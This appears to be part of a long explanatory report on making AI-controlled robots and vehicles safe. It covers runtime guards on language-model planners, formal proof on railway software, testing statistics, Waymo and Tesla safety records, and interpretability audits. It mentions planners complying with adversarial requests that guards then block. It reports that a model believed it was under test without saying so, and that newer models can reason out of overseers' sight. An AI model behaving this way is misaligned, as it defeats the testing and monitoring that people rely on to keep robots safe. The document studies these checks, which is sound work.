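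The policies are in a database that people can read. Without retraining anything, an operator can therefore require human approval for an action in a room shared with people but allow the same action freely in simulation.

Qin and colleagues tested the layer only in simulation, where it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions over 1,000 trials. When conditions changed during a task, the layer reduced how often robots carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. Recovery succeeded in 90.7% of cases. For comparison, they also built versions of RoboGuard and of a constitution-based filter. These were equally good at blocking actions before they began, but detected none of the violations that arose later, because they did not check actions already under way. The layer detected 61.3% of those later violations, so it still missed more than a third.

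Zhu and colleagues tested ongoing checks on a physical arm. Their system, LEASH, has three gates: one reviews the request, one reviews each proposed action, and one pauses the robot just before it opens its gripper or pours. Each gate sends the current camera images and a written safety policy to a "decision model", a fast learned model that returns a score, and the software blocks anything that scores too low. In one simulated task, the second gate rejected a route that would have carried a cup of water over a laptop, and the planner found a route around the laptop.

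The table shows how often each model caused harm or came close to it, for example by carrying a knife over someone's hand. The simulation had 92 tasks with three runs each, and the physical arm had 13 tasks with one run each.

| Model in control | Simulation, unguarded | Simulation, LEASH | Physical arm, unguarded | Physical arm, LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
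| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The gates may not account for all of the reduction in harm, because LEASH also puts the safety policy in the planner's instructions, and the unguarded robots did not have it. In simulation, the first gate stopped only about half of the requests that were unsafe from the start. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which had been given the policy, refused the rest. A capable model with a stated rule can therefore refuse many unsafe requests that a gate misses. Gemini 4 Argon appears to have ignored the policy in some simulated runs, which accounts for part of the harm that remained.

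LEASH added less than 2% to the time GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol spent on a simulated task. It did not make robots good at working near people. On the physical arm, four of the models never safely completed either of two tasks involving a knife and a person's hand, with or without LEASH. In many of those runs, the robot declined the task or never started it.

### Checking a history with a solver

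Some rules concern the order of events, so checking actions one at a time cannot enforce them. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with "skills", packages of instructions and tools that an AI agent can use. A skill usually comes with a written specification of what the agent must and must not do, but typically nothing enforces it.

Their main example is an agent that prepares data for a self-driving car. It estimates how the car's camera moved, then uses the estimate to pick out other moving objects in the video. The specification requires the agent to validate the estimate before using it, but in one run the agent skipped that step. Every command was legitimate and the final output passed its format check, but an error in the unvalidated estimate could make the car treat a pedestrian as background.

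VIGIL handles each new command in four steps:

1. It converts the raw record of commands into a list of events, such as "the agent produced estimate M".
2. It applies the written rule to those events. With O for "at some earlier moment", the rule becomes G (use(M) → O validate(M)).
3. It gives the rule, the history and the pending command to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together.
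4. If they contradict each other, VIGIL blocks the command and reports which event caused the contradiction.

On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL detected 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. A solver of this kind does not miss a contradiction in the statements it receives, so the errors must have arisen earlier, in the conversion of the record or the wording of the rule, unless some of the labels were wrong. VIGIL also receives only commands, so it has no record of anything forbidden that a script does internally.

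Li and colleagues then examined 216 runs of published skills from companies including NVIDIA and Databricks, and confirmed violations in 34 of them. At least one involved a defect in how NVIDIA's specifications fitted together, which the company acknowledged. Still, violations in about one run in six suggest that writing a rule down is not enough to ensure that an agent obeys it. Most of this work was on software tasks, although VIGIL also ranked first on a benchmark for household robots.

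### Where the guarantee ends

All these designs have at least one step that nobody can prove correct.

| Design | What ordinary software does exactly | What the result still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Nothing beyond inserting the text | The model's reading of the rules and its willingness to apply them |
| LEASH | Blocks whatever a gate rejects | The learned scores of the gates |
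| RoboGuard | Checks the plan against the formulas | The map, and a language model's translation of the rules |
| Runtime governance | Routes every action through the checks | Complete policies, and data that reveal a violation |
| VIGIL | Finds contradictions between events and rules | A complete record and a correct translation of both |

Even a correct formula restricts only the behaviour it describes. RoboGuard can forbid a robot to enter a room, but its formulas don't describe how the robot swings its arm as it moves. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logic may be unsuitable when safety depends on the details of movement. A barrier function can handle some of those details, but it needs a measurable boundary, which an instruction such as "don't frighten the child" doesn't provide.

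Outside checks are useful because they can work even if the model doesn't behave safely. RoboGuard provides the clearest evidence. Its planner complied with 92.3% of the tailored requests, but the robot carried out only 2.3% of them. The LEASH results are more mixed. With the same gates, GPT-6 Astra caused no harm in simulation, while GPT-6 Luna caused harm in 12.7% of runs. A poor planner proposes more unsafe actions, and some get past the gates. An outside check with a learned judge therefore reduces the dependence on the model but doesn't eliminate it.

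An advocate of training could also argue, largely correctly, that outside checks depend on training for their common sense. RoboGuard needed only three general rules because a trained model could interpret them in an unfamiliar office. A check with no learned part would cover only the hazards that someone had listed. But this doesn't show that training the planner is enough, because the guard's model has an easier task. It doesn't have to satisfy the user, and its input never includes the user's arguments.

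However, the guard is not fully independent of the planner. Both used GPT-4o in the original experiments, so if that model tends not to treat a hammer as a weapon, both may miss the danger. A guard that uses a different model might miss fewer of the dangers that the planner misses, though none of these experiments measured that.

The right mix of coded rules and learned models depends on the limit. In physical trials, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Luna both struck the tabletop, and Grok 4.7 also hit a camera mounted on the robot's wrist. This part of the harm did not come from misunderstanding a scene. A coded limit on where the arm may go could prevent most collisions with a table whose position is known, whatever model is in control. Recognising that a phone shouldn't go in water takes a learned model, and for limits like that a designer has reason to use all three methods together. Google DeepMind's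 *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* similarly recommends combining its action model with a reasoning model that recognises hazards, and with separate safety-critical controllers that prevent collisions and limit force.

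## What proof and testing can each establish

A coded limit on where a robot arm may go and a trained tendency to avoid putting phones in water could both pass a thousand tests. For the coded limit, engineers can also work out from the program's text what it will do on every input, including inputs nobody has tried. A learned policy has no such text, so the evidence for it comes mostly from testing.

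### Two ways to prove something about a program

In model checking, engineers describe the machine as a finite number of states and the moves between them. Software starts from the permitted starting states and repeatedly adds every state that one more move can reach, until it finds no new ones. If none of these states breaks the limit, no run can break it. If one does, the software prints the moves that lead there. This takes an instant for the simplified sidewalk robot with its 80 states, but much longer once the description includes a few pedestrians.

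Theorem proving uses an argument instead of a search. Suppose a program lets a robot roll at most half the remaining distance to the kerb in each step. With d for the distance before a step and d′ for the distance after it:

d′ ≥ d / 2

The robot's distance from the kerb is above zero at the start. Each step halves it, and half of a positive distance is still positive, so the robot never reaches the kerb, whatever distance it starts from and however many steps it takes. Testing could only sample the starting distances. Software can check each line of such a proof and find many of the easier proofs unaided, but people have to supply the harder ones.

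Both methods lead to a conclusion of the same form:

(assumptions) → (every run of the program meets the specification)

One assumption in the example is that the wheels roll no further than the program commands. If they slide on wet leaves, the robot can end up in the road even though the theorem is still true. The other assumptions, such as correct sensing and working brakes, are much like those behind any safety filter. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for capturing space debris that appeared to meet its requirements in simulation, until tests on a physical version revealed the limits of the hardware.

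A proof also takes the specification as given, so it can't show that the specification is wrong. A proof that the A320's braking software met its specification would have confirmed that the software keeps the spoilers locked in a landing like the one at Warsaw.

### Paris Metro line 14

Railways have the best record with proved software. In the late 1980s the Paris transport operator RATP introduced SACEM, a computer system that supervises train speeds on a suburban line. Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, recounts that on-site trials revealed unsafe behaviour after the planned testing had finished. Experts then used manual proof to find and fix bugs that the tests had missed.

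For line 14, a driverless metro that opened in 1998, RATP required its supplier to use the B method. Engineers start with an abstract model, which might state only that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. They add detail in stages until software can translate the model into ordinary program code. At each stage, they have to prove that the more detailed version does nothing the earlier one ruled out. Each small claim they have to prove is called a proof obligation.

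Ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues (2026) report in *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* that Line 14 of the Paris Metro needed 27,800 proofs for more than 115,000 lines of B. Software completed over 90% of the proofs automatically, and people had to work on 8.1%, or about 2,250. The engineers ran no unit tests, which check pieces of a program separately, on the safety-critical components, but they did test the assembled system. Bonvoisin reports that the software had needed no modifications by 2016. According to CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro*, it has run reliably for over 25 years, though CLEARSY sells the proof software and so has a commercial interest in reporting its success.

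The method has spread to other rail systems. The development of a shuttle at Roissy airport involved 43,610 proof obligations, and Alstom's Urbalis 400, whose development also used B, controls trains on more than 100 lines worldwide. On New York's Canarsie line, Siemens had to handle trains with and without the new equipment on the same tracks. The company's engineers concluded that the whole development cost less than a conventional one would have, because fewer errors were found late.

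A clean service record can't show how much of the safety is due to proof and how much to careful engineers. RATP also applied proof to software that suppliers had already validated, and Bonvoisin writes that this revealed unsafe bugs every time, early enough to fix them before the software entered service. He headed the RATP division responsible for this work, so he is hardly neutral, but finding bugs is more concrete evidence of proof's effect than an absence of accidents.

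These proofs are possible partly because a railway is a simple environment. A train's position is a single number, the distance along a track, which comes from beacons at known points and a count of wheel turns. The main condition is whether the track ahead is clear for at least the braking distance, and when in doubt the train can nearly always brake. Platform doors and tunnel walls keep most other things off the track, so the software doesn't have to tell a pram from a suitcase. These barriers help justify the assumption that nothing else is on the track, which would be unrealistic on a shopping street.

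Proved software can still send a train into danger if it uses a wrong track map, so RATP also checks the maps and other settings with a separate tool. Ter Beek and colleagues explain that the original proofs for Urbalis 400 showed that the code met its specification, but not that the specification kept trains apart. Further models had to connect the trains' real positions with the protected zones that the software calculates around them. Engineers face the same problem when relating a real ambulance to a detector's report of one, but it is easier to solve when both things being related are distances. In 2016, Bonvoisin thought that the software was almost mastered but that the system as a whole was "by far" not.

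### The rule of three

Where nobody can write a proof, testing can at least put a ceiling on the failure rate. Suppose a machine fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how large p can be before a clean run becomes implausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

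p ≈ 3 / n

If a machine completes n trials without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. They call this the rule of three. It holds because a machine with a higher failure rate would pass all n trials less than one time in twenty.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time for one machine, at one trial an hour |
|---|---|---|
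| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 125 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 342 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

A company could realistically show that its detector misses at most one ambulance in a thousand. It would need 3,000 encounters without a miss, with different ambulances, in all weathers, and in conditions like those in service. If the detector misses one ambulance, the upper bound on its miss rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of encounters, so the company needs 4,700 encounters in total. A miss rate of one in a thousand may be good enough for a sidewalk robot.

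The rule also shows how little a clean service record can establish. For a single installation, eighteen years without a failure is at most about 158,000 hours of operation, which rules out only failure rates above roughly one in 53,000 hours. Any justification for believing that line 14's software is much safer than that must come from the proof.

### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, it would have to cover:

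3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars do sometimes kill people, estimating their death rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles. If they are in fact 20% safer than human drivers, showing that they are safer takes about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of a conclusive result, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so testing for them takes far fewer miles. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

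Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive their cars enough to prove them safe before selling rides to the public. The 100-car fleet they assumed was larger than any known at the time. Waymo alone now has thousands of cars, and in the summer of 2026 it passed 275 million miles or came within days of doing so. But it accumulated those miles by carrying passengers, so the evidence came too late to inform the decision to sell rides. Simulation can supply more miles in advance, but the resulting bound applies to simulated traffic, and someone has to show separately that real traffic resembles it.

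### Failure rates that no test can reach

Aircraft controls must meet a much stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

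The two NASA researchers then examine ways around this. One is to track how a program's failure rate falls as developers repair it, since each repair should make it more reliable. A curve fitted to those rates might predict when the program will be reliable enough. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six versions. Butler and Finelli extended that program's curve and found that developers would have to remove 23 bugs. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing, even if the curve holds that far out, which nobody could check.

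Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the software and combine their outputs by vote. If the versions fail independently, modest reliability in each gives very high reliability together. But tests could confirm independence at that level only by running long enough to observe joint failures, which would again take impractically long.

Slow systems are an exception. If a program receives one input a month and a tester can try ten a second, testing to the same standard takes an average of 16 days. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second in service, so the tester can't try inputs any faster than the controller receives them.

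Butler and Finelli argue that testing alone can't show that a program is that reliable, even though it may well be. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly judges the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify to be "relatively modest". A proof doesn't provide a reliability figure either, because it rules out errors in the code relative to its specification but leaves an unmeasured chance that an assumption is false.

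### What an update does to the evidence

All of these calculations assume that the trials test the same system, used in the same way. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the software reliability specialist Lorenzo Strigini, who states the condition as "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used". The assumption no longer holds after a software update or a move to a new city.

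Suppose a fleet drives 17 million miles a month, about Waymo's average in the first half of 2026, and gets new software every month. If the mile count restarts with each version, a month without a death rules out only death rates above 18 per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the human rate.

That is too strict for most updates. If a release only changes the colour of a menu, the old miles still count. But engineers can't tell from the statistics which updates are harmless, and their own judgement can be wrong. Waymo's August 2025 release changed the software's predictions about other road users, and its cars began driving past stopped school buses.

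A company that has released many updates with a consistently low crash rate can reasonably argue that the next one will probably be fine too. But this record is evidence about the company's process for making updates, so it supports a forecast of the average release and can't rule out a single bad one.

Strictly speaking, an update also invalidates a proof, but engineers can run the proof again on the new code. Bonvoisin reports that RATP's first proof on a project costs about as much as conventional checking, and that later changes cost much less to prove. A developer that retrains a learned policy can usefully rerun stored tests, but it can't repeat 275 million miles of driving in traffic.

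### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is also a program, so in principle engineers can prove things about it. They specify a set of inputs and a condition that the output must satisfy for all of them. A common method calculates a range for each number in the network. Take a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 2, and the output:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

Suppose y must never be negative. The first term is between 0 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1, so these ranges show only that y is between −1 and 2. Splitting the inputs in half proves that y can't be negative. For x from 0 to 1, the second term is 0, so y is between 0 and 1. For x from 1 to 2, the first term is at least 1 and the second is at most 1, so y is at least 0. Larger networks may need an enormous number of splits, so the research is largely about calculating tighter ranges and splitting in better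 places.

An annual competition measures progress in verifying neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 main sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 24 main sets by July 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving the claim in 1,982 and finding an input that refuted it in the other 1,182. Second place went to a tool that its developers built in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

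The 94% covers problems chosen by the participants, most of which had to be solvable within minutes, so it does not measure the share of real safety questions that these tools can answer. Some problems involve full-size networks, including an image classifier with 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers), but others use greatly reduced ones. The competition's object detector is a version of YOLO, a widely used design, with its main part replaced by a much smaller network and images only 52 pixels square. The two vision transformers, miniature relatives of the networks in many current robots, have under 80,000 parameters each and classify only about 60% of their test images correctly.

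Verification tools can be wrong. The winning tool gave one answer that was incorrect or lacked the required evidence, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 such answers, and an unfinished newcomer gave 955. This is partly because computers round numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not fully apply to the network as it runs. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to supply proofs that other software can check, and they still call the verification of neural networks "an open problem".

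Some of the claims in the competition are real safety requirements. One group concerns 45 small networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished, whereas the competition allows about two minutes for each. Another group concerns whether a learned safe set is safe, meaning that for every state within given bounds, the machine must obey its constraints and be unable to leave the set. These problems have between two and six inputs, such as positions and speeds. It is therefore possible to prove that a learned component meets a requirement, much as with a coded one, provided that somebody can state the requirement in terms of the component's inputs.

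### Why "recognises ambulances" has no specification

For a camera, nobody can. The specification would have to be:

for every image x that shows an ambulance, the network reports "ambulance"

The first half needs a definition, in terms of pixel values, of the images that show an ambulance. Anyone who could write that definition would already have a perfect ambulance detector and would not need to train one.

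Researchers therefore prove something weaker, called local robustness. They take one image x₀ that a person has labelled, and a small number ε, and ask whether the network's answer stays the same for every image in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than ε. This is a good specification and covers an astronomical number of images, but nearly all of them look the same to a person. Moving a white ambulance one pixel to the left against a dark wall changes the pixels along its edge by far more than ε, so the proof doesn't cover that shift. One set of problems in the competition does deal with camera movement, over distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. If the network mistakes a particular ambulance for a bread van, a robustness proof may show only that it makes the same mistake for every image within ε of that one.

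Making a classifier more robust can also make it less accurate. The competition includes classifiers that a researcher trained so that such proofs would succeed. On small photographs in ten categories, one of them is right 83.5% of the time, and for 66.0% of the photographs it is provably right under brightness changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 in each pixel. A classifier of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, is right 57.2% of the time and provably right under changes of that size for 35.5% of the photographs.

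One attempt to prove something about vehicles instead of pixels uses a second network that generates pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance. The proof must show that, for a small range of distances and surroundings, the network being verified estimates the distance correctly from the picture. But the generator defines what a vehicle looks like, so the proof doesn't cover any vehicle that the generator can't draw, and nobody has proved that the generator is correct.

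### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's record is the best evidence that a largely learned system can be trusted on the road, even without proof that the whole system drives safely. Its cars rely heavily on learned components, with a separate layer that checks their plans. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas up to June 2026. The table compares its crashes with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance. Some of the counts are worked out from the published differences.

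| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo takes its own counts from reports that federal rules require it to file, and the human figures from police records and mileage in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier study by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles.

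Chance can't explain differences this large. Waymo's cars had three serious crashes, so the number to expect in another 271 million such miles could plausibly be as high as nine, which would still be 85% below the human figure. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes because police never hear of about 32% of them, but even without that correction, its cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

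The choice of benchmark matters more. Waymo's figure for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while its own rate hardly differs between the two cities. Kalra and Paddock's national figure was 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, close to Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes. The local comparison is fairer because the national figure includes long stretches of freeway and counts injuries differently. But the "82% fewer" figure depends on Waymo's model of how dangerous its streets are for human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat, and nobody has published that comparison on this scale.

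Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates also call the data incomplete and question how the company presents its technology to the public. Under its published method, Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has obtained a police report confirming this, so some recent cases may be missing. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, and police data on human drivers leave out the equivalent crashes. The table wouldn't show it if a stalled robotaxi made two other cars collide or held up an ambulance.

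The record also contains less evidence about deaths than it appears to, because the top row combines them with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the 271 million miles Waymo had driven up to June 2026. Even if Waymo had none, that mileage would fall just short of the 275 million needed to claim a death rate as low as that of human drivers.

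None of this is nearly enough to cancel out the difference in injuries. For a city deciding whether robotaxis make its streets safer, a large measured reduction in injuries is better evidence than a proof about one component. In December 2025, after about 170 million miles, Waymo was reporting 92% fewer serious crashes, so the advantage has also lasted through another half-year of updates.

The useful measure for a behavioural limit is violations per encounter rather than crashes. Waymo linked no collisions to the fault that let its cars pass stopped school buses, so crash counts would not have revealed it. If its cars had 3,000 independent encounters with stopped buses and no violations, Waymo could claim a violation rate of at most one in a thousand for that software version. Its cars probably meet that many stopped buses fairly quickly, but its recall report does not give the number of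 encounters.

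## Auditing rules, learned behaviour and records

Many audits depend on information that the builder holds. For example, only Waymo can say how many stopped school buses its cars have encountered. Splitting an audit into four questions helps because each needs different evidence.

| Question | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|
| What does the limit say? | Its wording, the definition of each condition, and any thresholds |
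| Is it in the running software? | The version on each machine, and a way to match it to the version examined |
| Can anything override it? | The priority order, and a list of everyone and everything that can get past the limit |
| Did it hold in use? | Counts of violations and encounters, with some evidence from outside the machine |

Suppose a company publishes the code that keeps its robots on the sidewalk. Anyone can read the limit, but a particular robot may be running an older version. An auditor can check by calculating a fingerprint for both the published code and the robot's copy. A fingerprint is a short number that depends on every character of a program. If the two fingerprints match, the programs are almost certainly identical.

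Even then, something else may control the machine. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. On other machines, a remote assistant or a technician's test mode might have the same effect.

Outsiders can sometimes answer the fourth question without access to the software. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos. Because the speed limit is public, a camera on the street can be enough to show a violation, though not how common violations are. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis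 speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026).

### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it at all times. In October 2020 Tesla gave a small group of early users a version with a feature called "rolling stop". It let a car pass through an all-way stop, where drivers from every direction must stop and take turns, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions, all of which had to be true:

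1. The driver had enabled the feature.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition was false, the car would come to a complete stop.

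Someone who has never seen the car can evaluate this list. At 5.6 mph, with a reaction time of half a second and dry brakes, a car needs about 1.8 metres to stop, so the main danger is hitting someone very close whom the software has missed. A reader can also see that the feature broke the law on purpose, and that more questions are needed because the recall report does not define "relevant" or "sufficient".

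NHTSA met Tesla on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the feature and its operating parameters. On 20 January Tesla decided to disable it in all 53,822 affected vehicles. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries that the feature had caused. Its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, explained how to find the software version on the car's touchscreen and which versions had the feature disabled. An owner could therefore answer the second audit question in a few seconds, but had to trust Tesla's statement about what each version contained.

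The case also shows the limits of written rules. The feature had been on public roads for almost 15 months before the first of those meetings, and a readable rule helps an overseer only once somebody outside the company reads it. Removing the feature also did not ensure that cars stopped. In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the test version of FSD, in which NHTSA had found several problems, including failure to stop completely at stop signs (Krisher, 2023, *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta*).

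### Replacing the code with a network

Tesla then replaced more than 300,000 lines of code with "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips" for driving on city streets, according to its release notes for version 12 of FSD. That version reached customers widely in early 2024.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had demonstrated an early version of the software in a live broadcast in August 2023. At one junction, the light for going straight was red, but the car began to move when the left-turn signal turned green, and Musk had to brake. He said the fix was to train the network on more video of such lights. With the old software, an engineer could have looked for the instruction that confused the two signals.

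The change also affects Tesla's 2022 promise, stated in the recall report, that later releases would keep the rolling stop disabled. An engineer could verify this in the coded software by finding the feature and checking that it was off. A learned policy has no such feature, so an engineer would have to test whether it rolls through stop signs, as it may if it learns from drivers who do. The release notes do not rule out that some coded checks remain around the network.

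### The investigation into traffic violations

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of traffic violations by cars using FSD. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, and estimates that 2,882,566 vehicles have the system. It reports no deaths. The two most common types of report involved cars entering junctions against red lights and cars moving into oncoming lanes.

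In six of the crashes, a car went through a red light and collided with other vehicles. In at least some of these, the car seems to have stopped completely before setting off. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, takes this as a sign that the software recognised the light and then made a bad decision. That is possible, but the car might also have mistaken another lane's green light for its own, as in Musk's demonstration, or stopped for a different reason.

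Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there. An auditor can test that by driving through the junction repeatedly. Finding out whether similar junctions are now safe is much harder, because that depends on which features of this one misled the software.

By December NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, some of which may describe the same incident. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency put 11 detailed requests to Tesla. They fit the four audit questions closely:

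| Question | Some of what NHTSA requested |
|---|---|
| What does the limit say? | How the system is designed to respond to signals, signs and lane markings |
| Is it in the running software? | The software and map versions at the time of each incident, and every relevant change since production began |
| Can anything override it? | How the system resolves conflicts between the map and the cameras, and what the driver did with the controls |
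| Did it hold in use? | Logs and video of each incident, and the miles driven with FSD engaged |

For each crash, NHTSA also wanted a timeline, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, of how the software classified the signal, what action it planned and what information it gave the driver. Investigators could use the timeline to distinguish between the possible explanations for a car stopping and then running the light.

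Assembling all this was slow. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records that a keyword search had left Tesla with 8,313 records to review by hand, at about 300 a day. After that, the company expected to process ten incidents a week, so 80 incidents would take eight weeks. A February memo from NHTSA (2026) says that logs and video also needed converting into a readable format. Electrek (2026) called the repeated extensions "a pattern of delays".

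In March NHTSA gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its tests and software changes, and agreed that these answers would cover only the current, supervised version of FSD. According to another NHTSA memo, Tesla was to write a detailed narrative for incidents without the agreed data. Such a narrative may be accurate, but it comes from the company under investigation and is harder for an auditor to check than a log.

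Sina reported that in early September 2026 the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage, and that NHTSA had not ordered a recall.

### Other explanations for the contrast

Regulators dealt with Tesla's code in ten days but had not dealt with its network after eleven months. This may be because code is easier for them to handle, but there are at least four other explanations.

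Tesla built the rolling stop deliberately, so its engineers knew what it did and how to turn it off. Nobody designed the cars to run red lights, and unintended behaviour is harder to diagnose in any kind of software.

The second case is also far bigger, with several kinds of violation and more than 50 times as many vehicles. People were hurt, so Tesla has more to lose in court from conceding a defect. In January 2026 the company was also answering three large requests from NHTSA at once, which it called "unduly burdensome".

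The recall of February 2023 is the best evidence that the behaviour of code, like that of a neural network, can be hard to describe. Before version 12, Tesla's software still had those 300,000 lines of code, yet its cars were breaking traffic laws in ways that no short list of conditions described. NHTSA found the problems by testing the cars. Tesla agreed to the recall within two weeks of NHTSA's request but did not accept the agency's analysis, so a quick recall doesn't show that anyone has understood the fault.

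The rolling stop was easy to audit because Tesla could state the whole behaviour in seven lines. Code makes such a statement possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a violation can arise from thousands of instructions that each look reasonable. The behaviour of a learned policy is even harder to state. Two cases from one company are too few to measure how much harder, but the 2022 discussion about parameters has no obvious equivalent for behaviour without parameters that anyone chose.

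### Reading a network from the inside

An auditor might instead use interpretability research, which tries to recover a network's rules from the numbers inside it. The field's most ambitious aim was to break a network into understandable components and explain how they produce its behaviour. That would come close to answering the first audit question for a learned policy.

Two leading teams have moved away from that aim. Smith reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team changed direction during 2025. Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at the AI company Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the team now favours research likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

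Translating a model's internal activity into words is going better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that uses two extra models:

1. Researchers take a list of numbers from inside the model they want to examine, at one moment in its processing.
2. The first extra model writes a description of that list.
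3. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers.
4. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals.

A description that allows a good reconstruction must contain information about the original numbers. It may still mislead a human reader, because the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with independent methods.

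They used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. If a robot's planner can recognise a test, the robot's good behaviour in that test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in a kitchen.

Another reason for wanting such tools, according to Lindsey, is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so an overseer who reads only their written reasoning may miss problems. Anthropic already runs monitors based on this kind of translation, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. For now, an auditor can use them to decide where to look, but still needs an experiment, such as removing a stop sign from the scene, to check whether the suspicion is right.

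Applying the method to cars would take more work. Both extra models start as copies of the model under examination, which is possible because that model can already process and produce text. A driving network that outputs only trajectories cannot produce descriptions in words.

### What a useful log contains

The fourth question depends on records, whatever controls the machine. For a coded limit, a decision log should contain the time, the software version, the software's output for each condition, the action it proposed, whether the limit blocked that action, and the command that reached the motors. An investigator can then work out which part failed.

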